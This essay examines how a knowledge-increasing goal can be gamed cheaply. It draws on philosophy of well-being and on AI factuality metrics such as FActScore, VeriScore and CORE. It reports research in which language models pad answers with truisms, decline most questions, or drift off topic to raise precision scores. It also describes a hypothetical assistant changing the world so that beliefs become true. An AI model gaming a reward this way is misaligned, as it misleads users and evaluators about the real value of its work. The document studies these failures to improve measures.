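# How a Goal of Increasing People's Knowledge Can Be Met Cheaply

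## Knowledge as part of a good life, and what it means to game it

Philosophers use the term well-being for how well a life goes for the person living it. Many of them think that knowledge, like friendship and pleasure, makes a life go better, even when the person gets no further use out of it. If they are right, anyone who wants to benefit people has a reason to increase what people know, and a school, a government or an AI system might take that as its goal. But such a goal is easy to game. One could teach people facts that hardly anybody would miss, or change the world so that beliefs people already hold become true. Either way, people end up with more true beliefs, but it is hard to see that anyone is much better off. To explain what has gone wrong, one needs to know what philosophers mean by knowledge and why they think it is good.

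### Three kinds of theory

A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for people in itself, not just as a means to something else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of cash hidden in a mattress, which is worth having only for what it buys. Health is useful too, but people also want it for its own sake. Knowledge is clearly useful, but philosophers disagree about whether it is also good for its own sake, as health is.

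Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, and this classification has become standard. According to hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggested that the good things might include moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty, and the bad things might include being deceived.

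The theories disagree about deception. Suppose a man's friends secretly despise him and he never finds out. For a hedonist, the deception does not harm him as long as it never worsens his mood. A desire theorist can say that it harms him if he wants not to be deceived. An objective list theorist reverses the order of explanation, saying that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, and that it would be bad for this man even if he did not care.

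Guy Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, points out that theories of well-being do not all answer the same question. Hedonism and objective-list theories are what he calls enumerative. They list the things that are good for people, though hedonism lists only one. A desire theory is explanatory. It explains why something is good for a person, and what is good then depends on that person's desires. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to turn a theory into a goal, because a theory can list knowledge as a good without specifying which knowledge counts or how much of it a person has. Fletcher also gives the items on his own list no relative weights.

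The gap shows in John Rawls's example of someone who could do important mathematics but prefers, knowing all the alternatives, to spend a lifetime counting the blades of grass on lawns. Parfit uses the case against desire theories, which may have to call this the best life for that person. Objective list theories seem better placed, but those that include knowledge still have a problem, because every lawn gives the counter another true and well-founded belief. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *"Objective Menu" Theories of Wellbeing* (2015), prefers to speak of a menu from which people can choose different things and nobody has to choose everything, but counting grass is not on it. Most people want that verdict, but the menu does not yet provide a rule for reaching it.

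### What it takes to know the way to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates talks about finding the road to the town of Larissa. Suppose a traveller comes to a fork and thinks the left-hand road leads there. This is a belief, something she holds to be the case. Her belief is true if the road does lead to Larissa, even if she chose it because she liked the trees. It is justified if she has good grounds for it, such as the word of a farmer who drives there every week. Good grounds can mislead, so a justified belief may still be false.

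Knowledge requires belief, truth and justification, and most philosophers think it requires something more. Suppose a storm knocked down a signpost overnight, and a stranger who had never heard of Larissa put it back up and happened to point it the right way. If the traveller relied on it the next day, her belief would be true and she would have a decent reason for it, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, and have proposed many extra conditions to exclude them, such as requiring that the fact caused the belief in an appropriate way.

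Understanding means grasping how facts depend on one another. The traveller understands the route if she can explain why the road bends south before turning towards the town, and can work out another way when the bridge is down.

Socrates asks why knowledge should be worth more than true belief, given that either one gets a traveller to Larissa. *The Value of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains Plato's answer that knowledge is more stable. A traveller with only a true belief may lose confidence and turn back when the road seems at first to head the wrong way.

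That advantage is practical, and it leaves open whether knowledge is better in itself. Linda Zagzebski uses coffee to illustrate the problem. A good cup from a reliable machine is worth no more than an equally good cup from an unreliable one, and by the same reasoning a true belief from a reliable source seems worth no more than the same belief from an unreliable source. Zagzebski concludes that the mistake is to treat a belief as a product that can be valued apart from its origin. In her view, the state of knowing includes how the person came to know. If the coffee reasoning holds, it doesn't matter how a belief and a fact came to match, and someone with the goal of increasing people's knowledge could deliver everything of value by making their beliefs true by any means.

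The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks the source of a belief matters. In the first of his 2023 Uehiro lectures, he counts a belief as justified when the evidence gives it a high probability, such as 0.95, and the person believes it because of that evidence. A rival account calls a belief justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Hurka compares such a process to an accurate thermometer, and doubts that the world is much better for containing one. Responding to evidence, however, exercises reason, which philosophers since Plato have thought valuable in itself.

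Hurka also compares knowledge with achievement and finds that both involve a match between mind and world, but in opposite directions. In knowledge, a person's beliefs have to fit the way the world already is, whereas in achievement the person starts with a goal and makes the world fit it. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Someone who learns the height of Everest adjusts a belief to the mountain, while someone who climbs it carries out an intention. An increase in knowledge should therefore come about through a change in what people think.

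### Whether knowledge is good in itself

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. *Common Themes* (Hurka, 2014) recounts how the British moral philosophers who came after him disagreed and accepted several goods, including knowledge and virtue. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross thought it clear on reflection that we value "an intelligent understanding of the world" at least as much as pleasure. His main goods were, in descending order, virtue, knowledge and, with some limits, pleasure.

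Ross ranked merely correct belief below knowledge because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, such belief lacks certainty and always rests partly on wishes, hopes or chance associations of ideas. The second reason seems unfair to a careful forecaster who gives a candidate an 84% chance of winning because the best polling data support that figure. Ross also held that knowing general principles is worth more than knowing isolated facts, and Hurka has developed this idea into measures of how much one truth explains.

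Among recent list theorists, Christopher Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, includes "meaningful knowledge", and the adjective helps exclude trivia. Fletcher's list omits knowledge and consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Ross and Hurka call knowledge good without adding "for the knower", and Hurka has questioned whether the phrase means anything. With or without that phrase, giving someone a worthless fact does little good.

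The usual argument for counting knowledge as part of a good life starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give its user, for life, whatever experiences they most value, such as the experience of writing a great novel, and they would never know a machine was producing them. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. Hurka thinks the user lacks achievement, because they have written no novel, and lacks knowledge, above all of their own place in the world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp warns against dismissing hedonism on a quick reading of this case. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, so a hedonist can expect people to value real activities for their own sake even if only pleasure ultimately matters.

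The example also supports less than people sometimes use it to claim. Someone on the machine is wrong about nearly everything they care about. Being so wrong may be terrible even if learning one more fact about a stranger's lawn is no benefit.

In an argument Parfit reports, hedonists imagine a person who has knowledge but neither enjoys it nor has any desire for it to continue. They say this state would not be good, and conclude that the value lies in the enjoyment. Parfit replies that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge without pleasure might be worth nothing, and so might pleasure in many kinds of object, while knowing something and strongly wanting to know it might together be worth a great deal. He offers this only as a possibility. If he is right, giving people facts they neither enjoy knowing nor want to know does them no good, however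 deep the facts are.

Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list for a different reason. To test whether something belongs on the list, he imagines two people with identical goods, gives one of them a little of the thing in question, and asks whether that person is now better off. Many people would say yes for knowledge. Fletcher suggests that adding it would count the same benefit twice, because in the persuasive cases the person has achieved an intellectual goal or exercised an intellectual virtue, and his list already covers both. A fairer test would use a fact that someone learns without seeking it or working it out. Suppose a stranger on a train explains the tides to one of the two, who had never wondered about them. That person plausibly gains something, but this judgement is much less certain than it would be for someone who had worked the tides out, which somewhat supports Fletcher's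 view.

Chase Wrenn argues in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable* that truth is at best the least of the intrinsic goods, and probably not one at all. The argument is based on truths that nobody has any reason to learn.

### The good, the theory and the score

Helping people know more still has a point on any of these critics' views. The critics disagree about what should increase when someone comes to know more. Even among people who agree that knowledge is good, it helps to distinguish the good itself from the theory of it and from the score. The good is whatever makes the person better off. A theory is an account of how much of that good a person has, for example one that counts justified true beliefs or gives extra weight to those that explain a lot. The score is the number somebody tries to raise, such as an average exam mark.

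A knowledge target is a goal or score that should track how much of the good of knowledge people have. An optimiser is any agent, human or machine, that searches for the action that does best on its target. Gaming means doing better on the target without supplying the good it should track. It requires no bad intentions, so even a conscientious teacher can do it. Pursuing knowledge can also have bad results that don't count as gaming. A student who drops all her friends to learn physics loses more than she gains, but she does learn physics.

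Suppose a ministry of education adopts the theory that people have more of the good the more justified true beliefs they hold, and uses a national quiz as its score. If the answers leak and pupils memorise a string of letters, marks rise but the pupils learn hardly anything new about the subject. The quiz no longer measures the good as the theory defines it, and a better quiz would help. Now suppose the quiz is perfect, and the ministry drills everybody in the registration plates of parked cars. Marks rise, and so does the number of justified true beliefs, but people have no more of the good than before. Improving the quiz can't fix this, because the error is in the theory.

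Something similar happened to pleasure in welfare economics. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, as Crisp notes. Partly for that reason, economists came to think of well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from people's choices and value in money.

A theory also has to decide how to treat error. Shelly Kagan, in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, supposes that knowledge is an objective good and asks what its opposite is, the thing that lowers well-being as knowledge raises it. Ignorance and false belief are the obvious candidates. The choice matters in practice, because a target that adds a point for each true belief and deducts nothing for a false one rewards an optimiser for giving people more beliefs, even if many of them are false. Someone who guesses the answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions, and believes every guess, would score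 about five hundred points.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls the version of this problem that worries AI researchers "perverse instantiation". A powerful system satisfies the stated terms of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 12*, includes the example of a system with the goal of making people smile, which acts on their facial muscles or brain chemistry and ignores the things that normally make them happy. Bostrom argues that the system may well know what its designers meant, but that this won't change what it does as long as its goal is smiles and not what they meant. A welfare goal that includes knowledge could be satisfied in the same perverse way. Such a goal is about what people know, so a system that only stores more facts in its own memory has not yet helped anyone.

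### Two cheap routes

One way to game a knowledge target is to supply trivial truths, which seem to add little or nothing to a life. For example, an assistant could give a woman forty new justified true beliefs in a day by telling her the number of blades of grass on each lawn in her street, with photographs as proof.

The other is world-shaping, which makes beliefs true, or easier to get right, by changing the facts instead of the beliefs. For example, if a man wrongly believes his sister's shop closes on Mondays, the assistant could pay her to close it then instead of correcting him.

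The two cases need different repairs. The woman knows what the assistant has told her, since she has good evidence and the counts are right. Excluding her case would take an account of which truths are worth knowing, because a stricter definition of knowledge would still include it. The man is closer to the traveller at the signpost. He may even have had a respectable reason for his belief, such as an old card with the shop's opening hours, but it became true because the assistant changed the world to fit his mind. Achievements have that direction of fit, and this one is the assistant's. The man has learned nothing, although a count of his true beliefs has gone up by one.

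## Counting truths about grains of sand and telephone numbers

The woman with forty blade counts has learned forty things, and a target that counts what people know must include all forty. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have a well-known argument against this sort of counting, called the trivial truths argument. They usually present it as a point about inquiry, not about well-being. If inquiry aimed only at truth, it wouldn't matter which truths an inquirer collected, but it plainly does. In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor (2012) collects several versions of the argument and then argues that they all fail.

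William Alston argues that if the only goal of thinking were to accumulate truths, memorising telephone directories would be as good a use of time as any, because each entry is short and almost certainly correct, and one volume holds thousands. He concludes that the goal must be truth about matters that interest people or are important to them. Susan Haack also divides the goal into truth and interest, and remarks that truths are a lot easier to get for someone who doesn't mind their being trivial. An optimiser that earns a point per truth has no incentive to avoid trivial ones.

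Michael DePaul makes the comparison more carefully. He starts with the large set of beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and all the evidence for it. He then imagines an equal number of justified true beliefs about simple sums and whatever is passing through one's mind. He suspects most people would call the scientific set better, though the two sets are the same size. Because the beliefs in the second set are also justified, his comparison is as strong an objection to counting items of knowledge as it is to counting true beliefs.

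None of this requires telephone numbers to be worthless. It is enough that an equal number of truths about physics would be worth more.

### Making truths without looking at the world

Learning a directory at least takes a directory and some effort. Logic produces truths with neither.

Suppose someone knows ten unrelated facts about her street, such as that the baker's door is green and that the bus stops outside number 12. She can join any two or more of them with "and" to make another truth. Each fact can be included or left out, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible selections. Excluding the empty one leaves 1,023 truths, ten of which are the facts she began with. Twenty facts would give her 1,048,575.

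Other constructions never run out. If it is true that the baker's door is green, it is also true that the baker's door is green or the moon is made of cheese, and any other sentence would do in place of the one about the moon. It is true as well that the door is not not green, and two more "nots" can always go in front. (Language models have a milder version of the habit, filling out their answers with things too obvious to be wrong.)

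Many philosophers would say the woman believes all these things, because she would agree to any of them if asked, at least to those short enough to follow. Treanor (2013) points out in *The Measure of Knowledge* that if they are right and everybody has infinitely many true beliefs, nobody knows a greater number of truths than anybody else. Even if each person has only finitely many beliefs, there are infinitely many truths, and taking a finite number away from an infinite collection leaves a collection of the same size. The number of truths Treanor doesn't know would therefore be the same now as when he was ten.

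A designer could decide to count only beliefs that people have consciously thought. This would slow the padding but not stop it, since the woman could recite her 1,023 truths in under three hours at ten seconds each. A stricter rule would refuse credit for anything that follows logically from what a person already knows, so her ten facts would count as ten. But that rule would also exclude most of mathematics, because theorems follow logically from axioms. A student who knew the axioms of geometry would get no credit for working through the proofs.

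### True beliefs about one's own beliefs

Beliefs about one's own mind still count under that rule. The fact that the baker's door is green does not entail that anybody believes it is, so when the woman notices that she believes it, she has a second truth. She can then add a third, that she believes that she believes it. Most people would probably lose track after three or four rounds, but they don't need that many, because a person with a thousand ordinary beliefs can have a thousand true beliefs about having them.

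Quassim Cassam's example of self-knowledge with little value is knowing that you believe you are wearing socks. In *The Value of Self-Knowledge* he contrasts it with what he calls substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you are a coward, which would be useful to anyone about to join the army. Some philosophers defend the first kind by saying that a rational person has to know what she believes in order to revise it. Cassam replies with a case from Christopher Peacocke. You see no car in the drive and conclude that your spouse is out, then remember that the car may be at the garage having its brakes mended, and withdraw the conclusion. You have weighed evidence and changed your mind by thinking about the car and your spouse, without thinking about your beliefs. Even if the defence worked, it would give people a reason to be able to notice their beliefs when they need to, but no reason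 to collect such observations.

Cassam doubts that even substantial self-knowledge is good in itself. One grand explanation of its value is that people must know themselves to be true to themselves. He imagines a fastidious teenager who drops popcorn on the cinema floor to fit in with his friends. The boy is not being true to himself, but he can stop pretending without learning that he is fastidious. Cassam prefers to say that self-knowledge tends to make lives go better in ordinary practical ways. If so, the value of learning that one is a coward depends on what one was about to do, such as join the army. A knowledge target based only on beliefs leaves this out. "I am a coward" and "I believe I am wearing socks" are both short, true and about one person's mind, and a scorer would need to know the person's plans to judge which is more valuable to learn.

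### Whether one truth is as much truth as another

Treanor objects to the trivial truths argument on the grounds that nobody has shown that the truths it compares are equal in amount. In his example, one door hides the exact distance between two grains of sand, and a second hides the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. An inquirer who could open only one door would choose the second, and according to the argument, her choice shows that she cares about something besides truth.

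Treanor then changes what is behind the doors. Now one hides the truth that a man named Affan has a daughter, and the other hides the truth that he has a daughter and a son. The inquirer would again choose the second door. Here, though, nobody would say that she cares about anything besides truth, because the second door simply offers more of it.

A natural objection is that this is a trick, since "a daughter and a son" joins two truths and a fair test would compare single truths. Treanor agrees about the test but questions whether the original pair passes it. The sentence about stars implies that stars form, that they form from clouds, that the clouds are made of molecular hydrogen, and that the clouds collapse. The sentence about sand implies that one thing is a grain of sand, that another is too, and that they are a specific distance apart. If we also count the existence of each grain,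 that makes five truths. The sentence doesn't determine whether the right count is one, three or five.

Counting only grammatically simple sentences would not help either. Bertrand Russell remarked that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Even "Affan has a daughter" can be rewritten as "Affan has a child and the child is female". German football commentators have a single word, *Anschlusstreffer*, for a goal that brings a team to within one goal of its opponent. English needs an extra clause, but an English fan who hears about the goal does not learn twice as much as a German one.

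Treanor compares counting sentences to passing a bottle of whisky round a room and counting the swigs to find out how much whisky there was. Swigs are a poor measure, and sentences are a worse one, because the largest swig is perhaps ten times the size of the smallest, while there is almost no limit to how much a sentence can contain. The trivial truths argument needs two truths that are the same amount of truth, one of them better to know than the other. Nobody can produce such a pair without a way of measuring truth, so the truth about stars may be better to know because it is more truth.

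This seems a sound reply to Alston, Haack and DePaul, but it doesn't give the designer of a knowledge target anything to write down.

Treanor has looked for a way to measure how much truth a text contains. His *Truth and Epistemic Value* compares a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The encyclopaedia obviously contains more truth, but a publisher could print it as one enormous sentence, and a count of sentences would then put the pamphlet ahead by 37 to 1. Some philosophers once hoped to translate everything into perfectly simple statements and count those, but nobody has found any. Counting the practical abilities a reader gains has the same problem, because it is no clearer where one ability stops and the next begins.

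He also argues that perfect units would not be enough. In *The Measure of Knowledge*, Treanor imagines Smith, who learns everything in the encyclopaedia, and Jones, who spends his life in a windowless room pulling out a tape measure and remembering each reading. Jones works so fast that he learns at least as many simple truths as Smith. Treanor thinks it obvious that Smith still knows more. DePaul could answer that Jones knows just as much but that Smith's knowledge is better. For someone designing a target, it matters little which of them is right, since both need a reason to give Smith the higher score.

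Treanor proposes that people know more when the world as they know it is more similar to the world as it is. In *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error*, Treanor (2019) describes two people who know equally many truths about Edinburgh. Charlie knows that it is the capital of Scotland and that it grew up around a castle. Zachary knows that it is not the number 5 or the number 6, and that Genghis Khan never went there. For all Zachary knows, Edinburgh could be a galaxy or a kind of processed cheese.

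This explains why Zachary's negative truths are worth so little, but similarity is no easier to count than truth. Two apples may both come from McIntosh trees and both be smaller than a billion light years cubed, but only the first similarity matters much. Nelson Goodman thought that any two things share equally many properties, and concluded that we would have to weight properties by importance, which changes with context and interest. Treanor hopes that the structure of the world makes some properties matter more than others. He admits that the measure has to include importance somewhere, and an optimiser can't use it until somebody specifies where.

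### Counting the answers a person can rule out

*Knowing more (about questions)* (Habgood-Coote, 2022) gives a measure that one can calculate. It starts with a list of the possible complete answers to a question. Suppose the question is who came to a party, and only Ann and Ben could have come. There are four possible answers: both came, neither came, only Ann came, or only Ben came. Learning that Ann came rules out two of them. Learning just that Ann or Ben came rules out one. The more answers people can rule out, the more they know about the question.

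This handles the case of the woman and her street. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, and once she knows all ten, she has ruled out 1,023 of them. Her conjunctions add nothing because no wrong combination is left to rule out.

However, the measure applies to one question at a time, and Habgood-Coote deliberately leaves aside which questions are important. He says that knowing a lot about contestants on *Drag Race* and knowing a lot about fundamental physics are both ways to know a lot. An optimiser that could choose the question would choose one with a great many possible answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions about twenty grains of sand, combined into one question, have over a million possible answers. He considers using the proportion of answers ruled out to compare different subjects, but adding up proportions would reward splitting questions into smaller ones. Ten yes-or-no questions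 scored separately would earn half a point each, for a total of five, while the same ten scored as a single question would earn just under one.

A question can also be answered trivially. "The people who came to the party came to the party" correctly describes the guests but doesn't identify them. Habgood-Coote relies on context to require a more informative answer, such as names. People usually know what kind of answer is needed without being told, but a written target would have to specify it.

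Perhaps the questions should be the ones people want answered. Ahlstrom-Vig and Grimm (2012), in *Getting it Right*, explain significance this way to answer one objection to the view that only true beliefs have basic value in inquiry. They go on to revise that view, making accuracy the basic value and true belief one form of it. Hardly anyone wonders whether the number of visitors to the David Hume memorial so far is even, so a true belief about it has little value, though it would matter to someone with a large bet on the answer. On their view, significance depends on human psychology, including a natural curiosity most people share.

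A target built on this idea would give the assistant no credit for counting blades of grass for a woman who doesn't care how many there are. It would work less well with Rawls's grass counter, who cares a great deal, so the assistant would get credit for counting for him. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm accept that he is making no real mistake, even if the rest of us can hardly make sense of him. The assistant could also make people curious. A weekly lawn-counting contest with generous prizes might make a whole town want to know the answers, and the assistant would then get credit for supplying them.

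Pritchard (2024), in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, holds that caring about truth means caring about weighty truths. On his view, a concern for truth is enough to explain why someone would rather learn the fundamental nature of the universe than the number of spoons in a cupboard, without a separate concern for significance. He compares inquiry to mapmaking, where a rough map of a whole region is better than an immensely detailed map of a single corner. He gives no rule for scoring maps, but the comparison suggests that a target should reward coverage.

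### Three ways to score a lawn

In the second of his Uehiro lectures at the University of Oxford, Hurka still counts truths, but he takes the value of a person's knowledge to depend on both how many truths the person knows and how significant each one is. He measures significance by generality, so a law of nature counts for far more than a fact about a lawn. He recalls that Robert Nozick, interviewing him for a job at Harvard, asked whether it was intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. Hurka says he didn't have as good an answer as he might have. He now answers that such knowledge has minimal value, and that trying to get it is almost always a mistake because there is something better to do with the time.

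That is sensible advice for a person, but small values can still add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that knowing a law of physics is worth 100 points and knowing the number of blades of grass on a lawn is worth 0.001. Knowing the counts for 100,001 lawns is then worth 100.001 points, more than knowing the law. Someone who heard one count every five seconds would hear them all in about 139 hours, much less time than it takes to learn physics.

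Cutting the value of each fact about a lawn to a millionth of a point would raise the number needed to 100,000,001, which would take nearly sixteen years to hear without sleep. This might be enough protection if conjunctions didn't count as separate truths, but if they do, 27 facts about lawns yield more than 134 million truths.

A threshold would give trivial truths no value. Hurka mentions that Gwen Bradford holds a similar view about achievements. If a truth had to be worth at least one point to count, truths about lawns would add nothing to a person's score, however many the person knew. Hurka objects that a large number of truths just below the threshold would then be worth less than a single truth just above it. On the same invented scale, a person who knew a million truths worth 0.999 each would score zero, less than someone who knew one truth worth 1.001. He finds this hard to believe,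 and the sharp line does look arbitrary.

Thresholds are easy to game as well. A hundred truths worth 1.001 each would together count for more than the law, so an optimiser would look for truths that barely pass the threshold. It could also join 1,001 blade counts with "and" to make one truth worth 1.001. To value the parts separately, a designer would have to know how to divide truths into their proper parts, and Treanor's point was that nobody does.

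Hurka introduces another device to deal with the endless logical equivalents of a single truth. He imagines sorting truths into a large but finite number of kinds. Within a kind, each additional truth has either no value or a value that falls rapidly towards zero. The number of kinds of truth a person knows then matters most. Suppose that lawns form one kind and that each new count is worth half as much as the one before. The total is 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 and so on, which never reaches 0.002, so counts for all the lawns in the world would still be worth much less than the law of physics.

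The result now depends on how truths are sorted. Hurka says that nature does not determine the sorting, and he suggests two ideas behind it. The first is that when the same facts make two propositions true, there is little or no gain in knowing both. This handles the conjunctions and the double negatives, but it doesn't group the counts of grass on two lawns, because different grass makes each count true. It also doesn't cover the woman's belief that she believes the baker's door is green, which is true because of a fact about her and not about the door. Those cases need his second idea, that it is better to know a greater variety of truths, and somebody has to judge what counts as variety.

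An optimiser would therefore invent new kinds instead of counting more lawns. If doormats, drain covers and letterboxes are each a separate kind, the first truth about each scores the full 0.001, and one truth from each of 100,001 kinds again outranks the law. Some of this variety might be worth having, as a rough map is. But the optimiser can just as easily separate lawns belonging to people called Alice from lawns belonging to people called Bob, and the pupil who learns about both has not seen any more of the world.

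Broad kinds would prevent this, but they would discourage deep study. If all of biology were one kind, with the first truth worth 100 points and each later truth worth half the one before, the eleventh would be worth less than 0.1. A promising biologist would then earn more points by switching to another subject.

Fixing the list of kinds in advance would help more. With no more than 50,000 trivial kinds, each worth less than 0.002 points in total, trivia could never add up to 100 points. But a list drawn up in 1800 would have left out genetics and computing, so somebody must be able to add to it. An optimiser would then gain by persuading that person to add trivial kinds, such as facts about drain covers.

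## Language models that score well by stating the obvious

Language models are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of existing text. Hurka did not design his points for a machine to maximise, but AI researchers have built scores that count the true claims in a text and trained language models to raise them. They had good reason to count claims, because models make things up and a long answer often mixes true statements with false ones, so a single verdict on the whole answer isn't much use.

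### The share of claims that check out

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a checker finds to be true. They asked models to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, split each biography into claims with one piece of information each, such as the person's year of birth, and checked each one against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the percentage of claims in a biography that Wikipedia supports, averaged over all the people the model agrees to write about. The 2023 version of ChatGPT made about 35 claims per biography and scored 58.3%.

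Every claim has the same weight in this calculation. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the score ignores recall, meaning how much of what belongs in a good answer the text covers. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a 500-question quiz given to KnowRL, a model that other researchers had trained to be more factual. KnowRL declined to answer 93% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 5.71%, compared with 2.00% for the model it started from, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

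A model can also raise its score by adding claims that are almost certain to be true. A biography with 10 true claims out of 20 scores 50%. Adding 20 claims that nobody could get wrong raises the score to 75%, even though the original errors remain. The human checkers in the FActScore study offered some protection against off-topic padding, because they could mark a claim as irrelevant, which lowered the score as much as marking it false. But they cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which language models split the text into claims and check whether Wikipedia supports each one.

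VeriScore, a later measure, extracts only verifiable claims and looks for evidence on the web. It also includes a form of recall. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation. If S is the number of supported claims and K is the number expected in a good answer, recall is S/K, capped at 1. The final score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose K is 20 and a text makes 30 claims, 15 of them supported. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75, and the score is 0.6. A one-sentence answer can no longer get a high score, but any supported claim counts towards the 20, whatever it is about.

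All these measures depend on splitting a text into claims, and the splitting is as unstable as one would expect from Treanor's argument. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

### Biographies made of truisms

Critics had long objected that counting truths would make telephone numbers as valuable as physics. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how a language model could exploit such a count. They pointed out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is a human. They also asked a version of ChatGPT to say something tautological about the French footballer Adil Rami several times in different words. It replied that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league.

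Next they trained models to write like this without being asked. They wrote a few sample biographies by hand, some uninformative and some repetitive, and had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produce many more in the same two styles. They then further trained both Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the results. After this training, the models wrote this way when given an ordinary request for a biography.

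Mistral's FActScore rose from 54.0% when it wrote normally to 83.0% when it wrote uninformatively. GPT-2 has very little information about anybody, but it reached 82.2% by writing uninformatively. With repetition, it scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model needs at least some information about a person to repeat, but can write that someone exists without any information about who they are.

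In another test, researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added uninformative or repetitive sentences to the end. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

Since the researchers taught the models to pad, these experiments show only that the score fails to detect padding, not whether a model would start padding by itself. Padding also worked less well on other subjects. On medical questions, under a similar measure that checks claims against search results, Mistral scored 83.4% writing normally and 83.6% writing uninformatively, while GPT-2's uninformative answers scored only 49.5%.

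### Keeping only the surprising claims

Jiang and colleagues propose a fix called CORE, which runs after a text is split into claims and before those claims are checked. It removes repetition by looking for entailment. If one claim follows from another, as "she is an athlete" follows from "she is an Olympic rower", CORE keeps at most one of them.

To decide which claims to keep, CORE measures how surprising each one is. The user, or a language model, first lists some truisms for the type of text in question. For biographies, these might be that the person exists, breathes and is famous. Another model then estimates the probability p of each claim given a truism, and the claim's weight is −log p. If there are several truisms, CORE uses the lowest weight. As a made-up example, if a famous person has a job with probability 0.8, the claim that she has one gets a weight of 0.22. If the probability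 that she won an Olympic medal for rowing is 0.0001, that claim gets a weight of 9.2.

CORE then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. It drops any claim that follows from a truism. The final score is the share of the remaining claims that the source supports, so the weights affect which claims get checked but not how much each one counts.

| Model and style of biography | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
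|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

With CORE, the normal biographies score about the same as before and rank highest again. The score for GPT-2's uninformative biographies falls from 82.2% to 0.68%, presumably because they contained almost nothing true besides truisms.

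The entailment test has a gap, at least in theory. It compares claims two at a time, and two conjunctions can overlap without either entailing the other. The woman who knows about the baker's door, the bus stop and, say, a postbox could combine these facts into three different pairs, and all three would pass. The splitting step should break up most sentences like that, so the gap matters only when splitting fails.

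Weighting claims by surprise is a bigger problem. Surprise distinguishes truisms from specific claims, but many specific claims are trivial. Suppose a lawn has 1,204,377 blades of grass. Given only that the lawn exists, the chance of exactly that number might be one in a million, which would give the claim a weight of 13.8, well above the Olympic medal. CORE would keep all forty grass counts that the assistant gave the woman for her street. Jiang and colleagues let the user add a yes-or-no judgement of relevance to the weights, which would remove claims about lawns from a biography. They also accept that CORE can't stop every way of inflating the score, and that it is only as good as the models that estimate entailment and probability.

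### When the score becomes the reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used factual precision as a reward in reinforcement learning, and did not teach the model to pad its answers. In this training, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

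The team, mostly from Meta, saw early on that precision alone would be a poor reward, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Rewarding detail as well creates a different problem, because a model could score very well by answering every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

They saw a milder version of this in an early experiment, when they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information about immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but only its first sentence was about Wildes.

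Their full reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that VeriScore rates as supported. The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause division by zero. The second part rewards detail. J is 1 if a language model used as a judge picks the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights given to detail and to the judge's choice. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

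The team trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, using different parts of the reward, and tested them on six sets of questions. The win rate below is how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
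| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
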